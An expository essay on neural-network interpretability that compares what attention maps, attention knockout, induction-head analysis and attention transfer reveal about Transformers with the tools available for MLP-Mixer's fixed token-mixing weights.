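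In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check using pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain belly and then a striped one. They matched features to human labels, allowing several features per label, and tested whether the matched features switched on when the stripes appeared and off when they disappeared. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the change. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

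They also list ways a dictionary can divide concepts badly. "Striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, or two concepts that often occur together may merge into one feature. In absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. A "dog" feature might not respond to poodles, for example, because the dictionary has a separate "poodle" feature. A dark area in a location map is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Through the LENS* (2026) raises the more general concern that one set of directions for all inputs can miss structure that is simple only within a small region of the activation space.

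Ablation avoids some of these problems because it measures a feature's effect even if the feature is mislabeled. But removing almost any large component from a token will change the output somewhat. An ablation result for a Mixer would be convincing only if removing the feature changed the prediction more than removing an equally large component in a random direction, and more than removing the best single unit.

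## What does attention offer besides a heatmap?

Attention also lets researchers test how information moves through a model. Each attention weight is a separate number in the computation, so they can block information from passing from one token to another and measure what changes. MLP-Mixer has no such number for each pair of patches, and losing these experiments matters more than losing the heatmap. How much it matters depends on how heavily Transformers rely on attention patterns that change with the input, and the evidence on that is mixed.

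### Blocking one token from reading another

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings, Filippova and a colleague introduced an experiment called attention knockout. Bastings and Filippova had earlier criticized attention as a saliency method.

The knockout sets a head's score for one pair of tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight for that pair zero. Suppose a head updates token C using weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on tokens A, B and C. Blocking A changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The other rows of the attention map and the other heads in that layer don't change. If the model then becomes less likely to give the right answer, it was using the information that the head passed from A to C.

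*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports that Geva and colleagues used knockouts to show that language models complete factual statements in stages, with essential information reaching the last position in specific layers. Knockouts can test such a sequence, which a heatmap could only suggest.

Knockouts have pitfalls too. Information can get around a single blocked layer through the skip connections, so *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, blocks a window of neighbouring layers. A knockout might also do damage simply because it changes the computation, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control.

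The method also works on image tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026) tests models on questions about one image when the input also includes distracting images. It blocks attention from the text to the distracting images in the middle layers, then counts how many of the errors caused by those images disappear.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention head splits into two parts. Its output for token i is

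$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{W}_O\mathbf{W}_V)\,\mathbf{x}_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{x}_j\big).$$

The product of the query and key matrices, **W**_Q and **W**_K, determines which tokens an attention head attends to, and the product of the value and output matrices, **W**_V and **W**_O, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues studied small language models that had attention but no MLPs. If we record the attention maps of such a model in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the output is a linear function of the input tokens (ignoring LayerNorm), so we can trace each token's contribution exactly.

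The split predicts particular mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and copies the same information each time, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

Their best-known circuit, the induction head, continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the input is 7 4 9 2 7. In the first layer, a head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at the 4 records that a 7 came just before. In the second layer, the induction head at the final 7 gives a high weight to the 4 because it follows an earlier 7. The head then copies the 4, making it the likely next token.

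Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The heads still read from the predicted positions. The weights also supported the explanation. The matrices that determine where these heads read tended to match a token with itself, and the matrices that determine what they copy tended to raise the probability of the copied token.

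The induction head's attention map would be an incomplete explanation. It highlights the 4, but the head attends to it because of the 7 just before it, and a different head supplied that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can miss the 7 too. When an attention weight is close to 1, a small change in the scores barely alters it, so the gradient is close to zero. A corrected gradient that holds attention weights constant would attribute nothing to the 7 through this route.

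Researchers can also move attention maps from one model to another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the attention maps of 16 heads from the first training checkpoint at which a language model could complete a repeated sequence, and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, although they had chosen those heads for their large individual effects.

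### The missing switch in a Mixer

In Mixer-B/16, information passes from one patch to another through the 384 hidden units of a token-mixing MLP. Each unit can read from every patch and write to every patch, so no weight affects only the route from patch 5 to patch 90. Zeroing patch 5's weights in **W**₁ stops it from sending information to any patch, and zeroing patch 90's weights in **W**₂ stops it from receiving information from any patch.

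A single hidden unit might add the values of patches 1 and 2, apply a ReLU, and write the result to both patches. If the patches hold 1 and −2, the sum is −1 and the unit writes 0 to each. Removing the unit's weight on patch 2 would stop patch 2 from affecting patch 1, but the unit would then write 1 to both patches, so patch 2's own update would change too. Subtracting patch 2's contribution to patch 1 in the effective mixing matrix would change nothing, because the matrix leaves out patch 2's effect on whether the ReLU is active.

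Running the MLP twice solves this. The first run is normal, and the second replaces patch 2's value with 0. We then take patch 1's update (1) from the second run and patch 2's update (0) from the first. This blocks exactly one route in one layer and adds little compute, since only a small MLP has to run again. Unlike attention knockout, it requires choosing a replacement value, and a different choice could change the result. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a Mixer.

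ResMLP and gMLP each mix patches with one matrix, so setting a single entry to zero blocks the direct route from one patch to another in that layer. For example, the entry in row 90 and column 5 is the only direct route from patch 5 to patch 90. MLP-Mixer has no such entry because there is a GELU between its two patch-mixing matrices, not because it lacks attention.

Researchers ran into a similar problem with Mamba, a sequence model without attention. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), they considered calculating what one token passes to another and subtracting it. But each Mamba layer first blends neighbouring tokens, so the next three tokens also carry some of the information they wanted to block. They instead replaced the token's state with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which blocks its information from all later tokens at once.

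They tried this on 700 facts, over windows of ten layers, and found that information flowed similarly to how it does in Transformers. But they couldn't draw strong conclusions about the last position, because the tokens in between had lost the information too. The same method would work on a Mixer, by replacing a patch's values with averages just before token mixing, and would have the same weakness.

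### Replacing attention with a constant

An experiment on attention is less informative if the model barely relies on its attention changing between inputs. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much six pretrained text Transformers rely on these changes. They replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, froze the rest of the model, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. Performance fell by an average of 8% across six tasks, and replacing only half of the maps caused almost no loss.

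The table gives their results for the base-sized RoBERTa, one of the six models. In the last column, each token reads only itself.

| Task (higher is better) | Original attention | Average maps | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
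| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Hassid and colleagues write that no result fell by more than 20%, but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell by about a third. The average maps kept nearly all the benefit of mixing on the task of finding names. In about 90% of the average maps, each token drew mostly on itself or its neighbours, a pattern that a fixed matrix like ResMLP's can reproduce.

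This is good evidence that many heads in these models do work that hardly depends on the input. However, the better models lost more, which suggests that the part of attention that varies with the input contributes to their success. The classifier may also have learned to make up for some of the damage. None of the six models processes images.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained text models from scratch with a fixed random mixing matrix. These models matched ordinary Transformers at adding ten-digit numbers and were slightly better at classifying the sentiment of reviews (92.6% against 90.6%). But they were clearly worse at predicting the next word in ordinary text, and when they had to look up a value given earlier in the sequence, they were right 11% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary Transformers.

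Another version kept its query and key matrices at random values but still computed a new attention map for each input. It scored 97% on the lookup task and formed induction heads. So for this task, having the map depend on the input mattered far more than training the matrices that produce it. These results show that tasks like lookup are hard for fixed mixing, but they don't show that a Mixer would fail at them, because a Mixer's mixing weights are trained and its GELU makes the mixing depend partly on the input.

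### Passing on only the attention pattern

For images, the strongest evidence that attention patterns matter comes from Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. They started with a large Vision Transformer that had learned to fill in hidden patches of images. They then trained a new network that copied this model's attention maps for each image and learned everything else from scratch.

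| Large Vision Transformer | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 83.0% |
| Copied attention maps | 85.1% |
| Trained to imitate the attention maps | 85.7% |
| Pretrained model, fully fine-tuned | 85.7% |

The attention maps alone passed on most or all of the benefit of pretraining. The new networks did not simply relearn the original's features, because their internal vectors were no more similar to the fine-tuned model's than an independently trained network's were. Copying maps from an untrained network lowered accuracy to 72.7%, so the benefit came from the learned patterns.

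The advantage was smaller when the images differed from the training data. On a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the fine-tuned model scored 56.5%, the network that imitated attention scored 54.3%, and the network that copied it scored 48.9%.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate attention from the rest of the network. The original model computes its attention maps from the image using all of its earlier layers, including the MLPs, and passes on about ten million numbers per image. Some of what the MLPs computed must reach the new network through these maps. Giving the new network the same average maps for every image would be more informative about Mixers.

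Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with smaller networks and 20 pretrained models from 11 families. They copied the weights that compute attention rather than the maps themselves, and also trained networks to imitate the maps. Both methods helped for seven families. For the other four, including CLIP and DINOv2, the new network did up to 5.1 percentage points worse than one trained from scratch.

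The failures came from differences in architecture. When Qin and colleagues gave the new network untrained versions of the original's extra components, all four families succeeded. An attention pattern is therefore useful only together with the network around it. The maps' accuracy in locating objects did not predict which families would fail, so a pattern whose heatmap fits the object well isn't necessarily more useful.

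### A task that suits a Mixer

Baherwani and colleagues also compared a Transformer with MLP-Mixer on two artificial tasks. In the linear-map task, the input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit depends on three of them. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions of the three bits differ between output bits but stay the same for every input.

The Mixer learned this task about ten times faster than the Transformer. With 32 bits, the Mixer still made progress, but the Transformer and five other architectures did not. This makes sense because the correct pattern is fixed, and a Mixer can store it directly in its weights.

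The other task used cellular automata, where a cell's next state depends on three neighbouring cells. When there are several possible rules, the model must also use earlier states to infer which one applies. Here the Mixer did worse than the Transformer. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the Mixer had to learn the same three-cell window separately at every position. Both tasks depend on positions, so neither tests whether a Mixer can choose which token to read from based on its content, as an induction head does. The study describes the Mixer's token mixing as a single learned matrix in one place and as an MLP elsewhere, so it isn't clear how much the mixing could vary with the input.

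The Mixer learned the linear map faster, but the Transformer was easier to investigate. Baherwani and colleagues saw two attention heads settle on the correct bits just as the model's error on one output position dropped. When they raised the attention scores of the correct bits, the Transformer quickly learned versions of the task it had previously failed to learn. Their evidence about the Mixer comes only from its training loss.

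### Fixed weights, and the work done in MLPs

The best argument for Mixers is that their weights are fixed, so researchers need to study them only once. If a hidden unit in a token-mixing MLP compares the left and right halves of the grid, it does so for every image. An attention map describes only one image, so a researcher has to look at many to generalize. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by studying a Transformer's weights directly, but their table of what a single head copies has an entry for each pair of tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. A token-mixing MLP in Mixer-B/16 has about 150,000 weights.

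Attention maps also leave out the MLPs, which do much of a Transformer's computation. Elhage and colleagues removed MLPs from their models partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness. Five years later, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes MLP layers as difficult to interpret because of superposition.

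Several experiments have measured how much MLP layers contribute to transformers. Qin and colleagues initialised a small Vision Transformer with only the MLP weights from a pretrained model, DeiT, which raised accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. Using only DeiT's attention weights raised it to 71.7%. The gap may be partly due to the MLPs having about twice as many weights. When Dong and colleagues tested transformers on memorising random pairs, freezing the MLPs at their random starting values lowered accuracy from 100% to 19%, while freezing the query and key matrices lowered it to 69%. The balance between MLPs and attention varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type language models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

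This reply weakens the claim that attention makes a Transformer transparent, but it doesn't make a Mixer easier to understand. A Mixer has channel-mixing MLPs too, and it also uses MLPs to move information between patches. In a Transformer, researchers can at least follow information from token to token before they understand what the MLPs do with it.

Mixer-B/16 has only 4,608 token-mixing hidden units in total, so a team could examine the input and output weights of all of them by eye. They might not learn much, since Tolstikhin and colleagues found no clear structure in the deeper layers of the Mixer they plotted.
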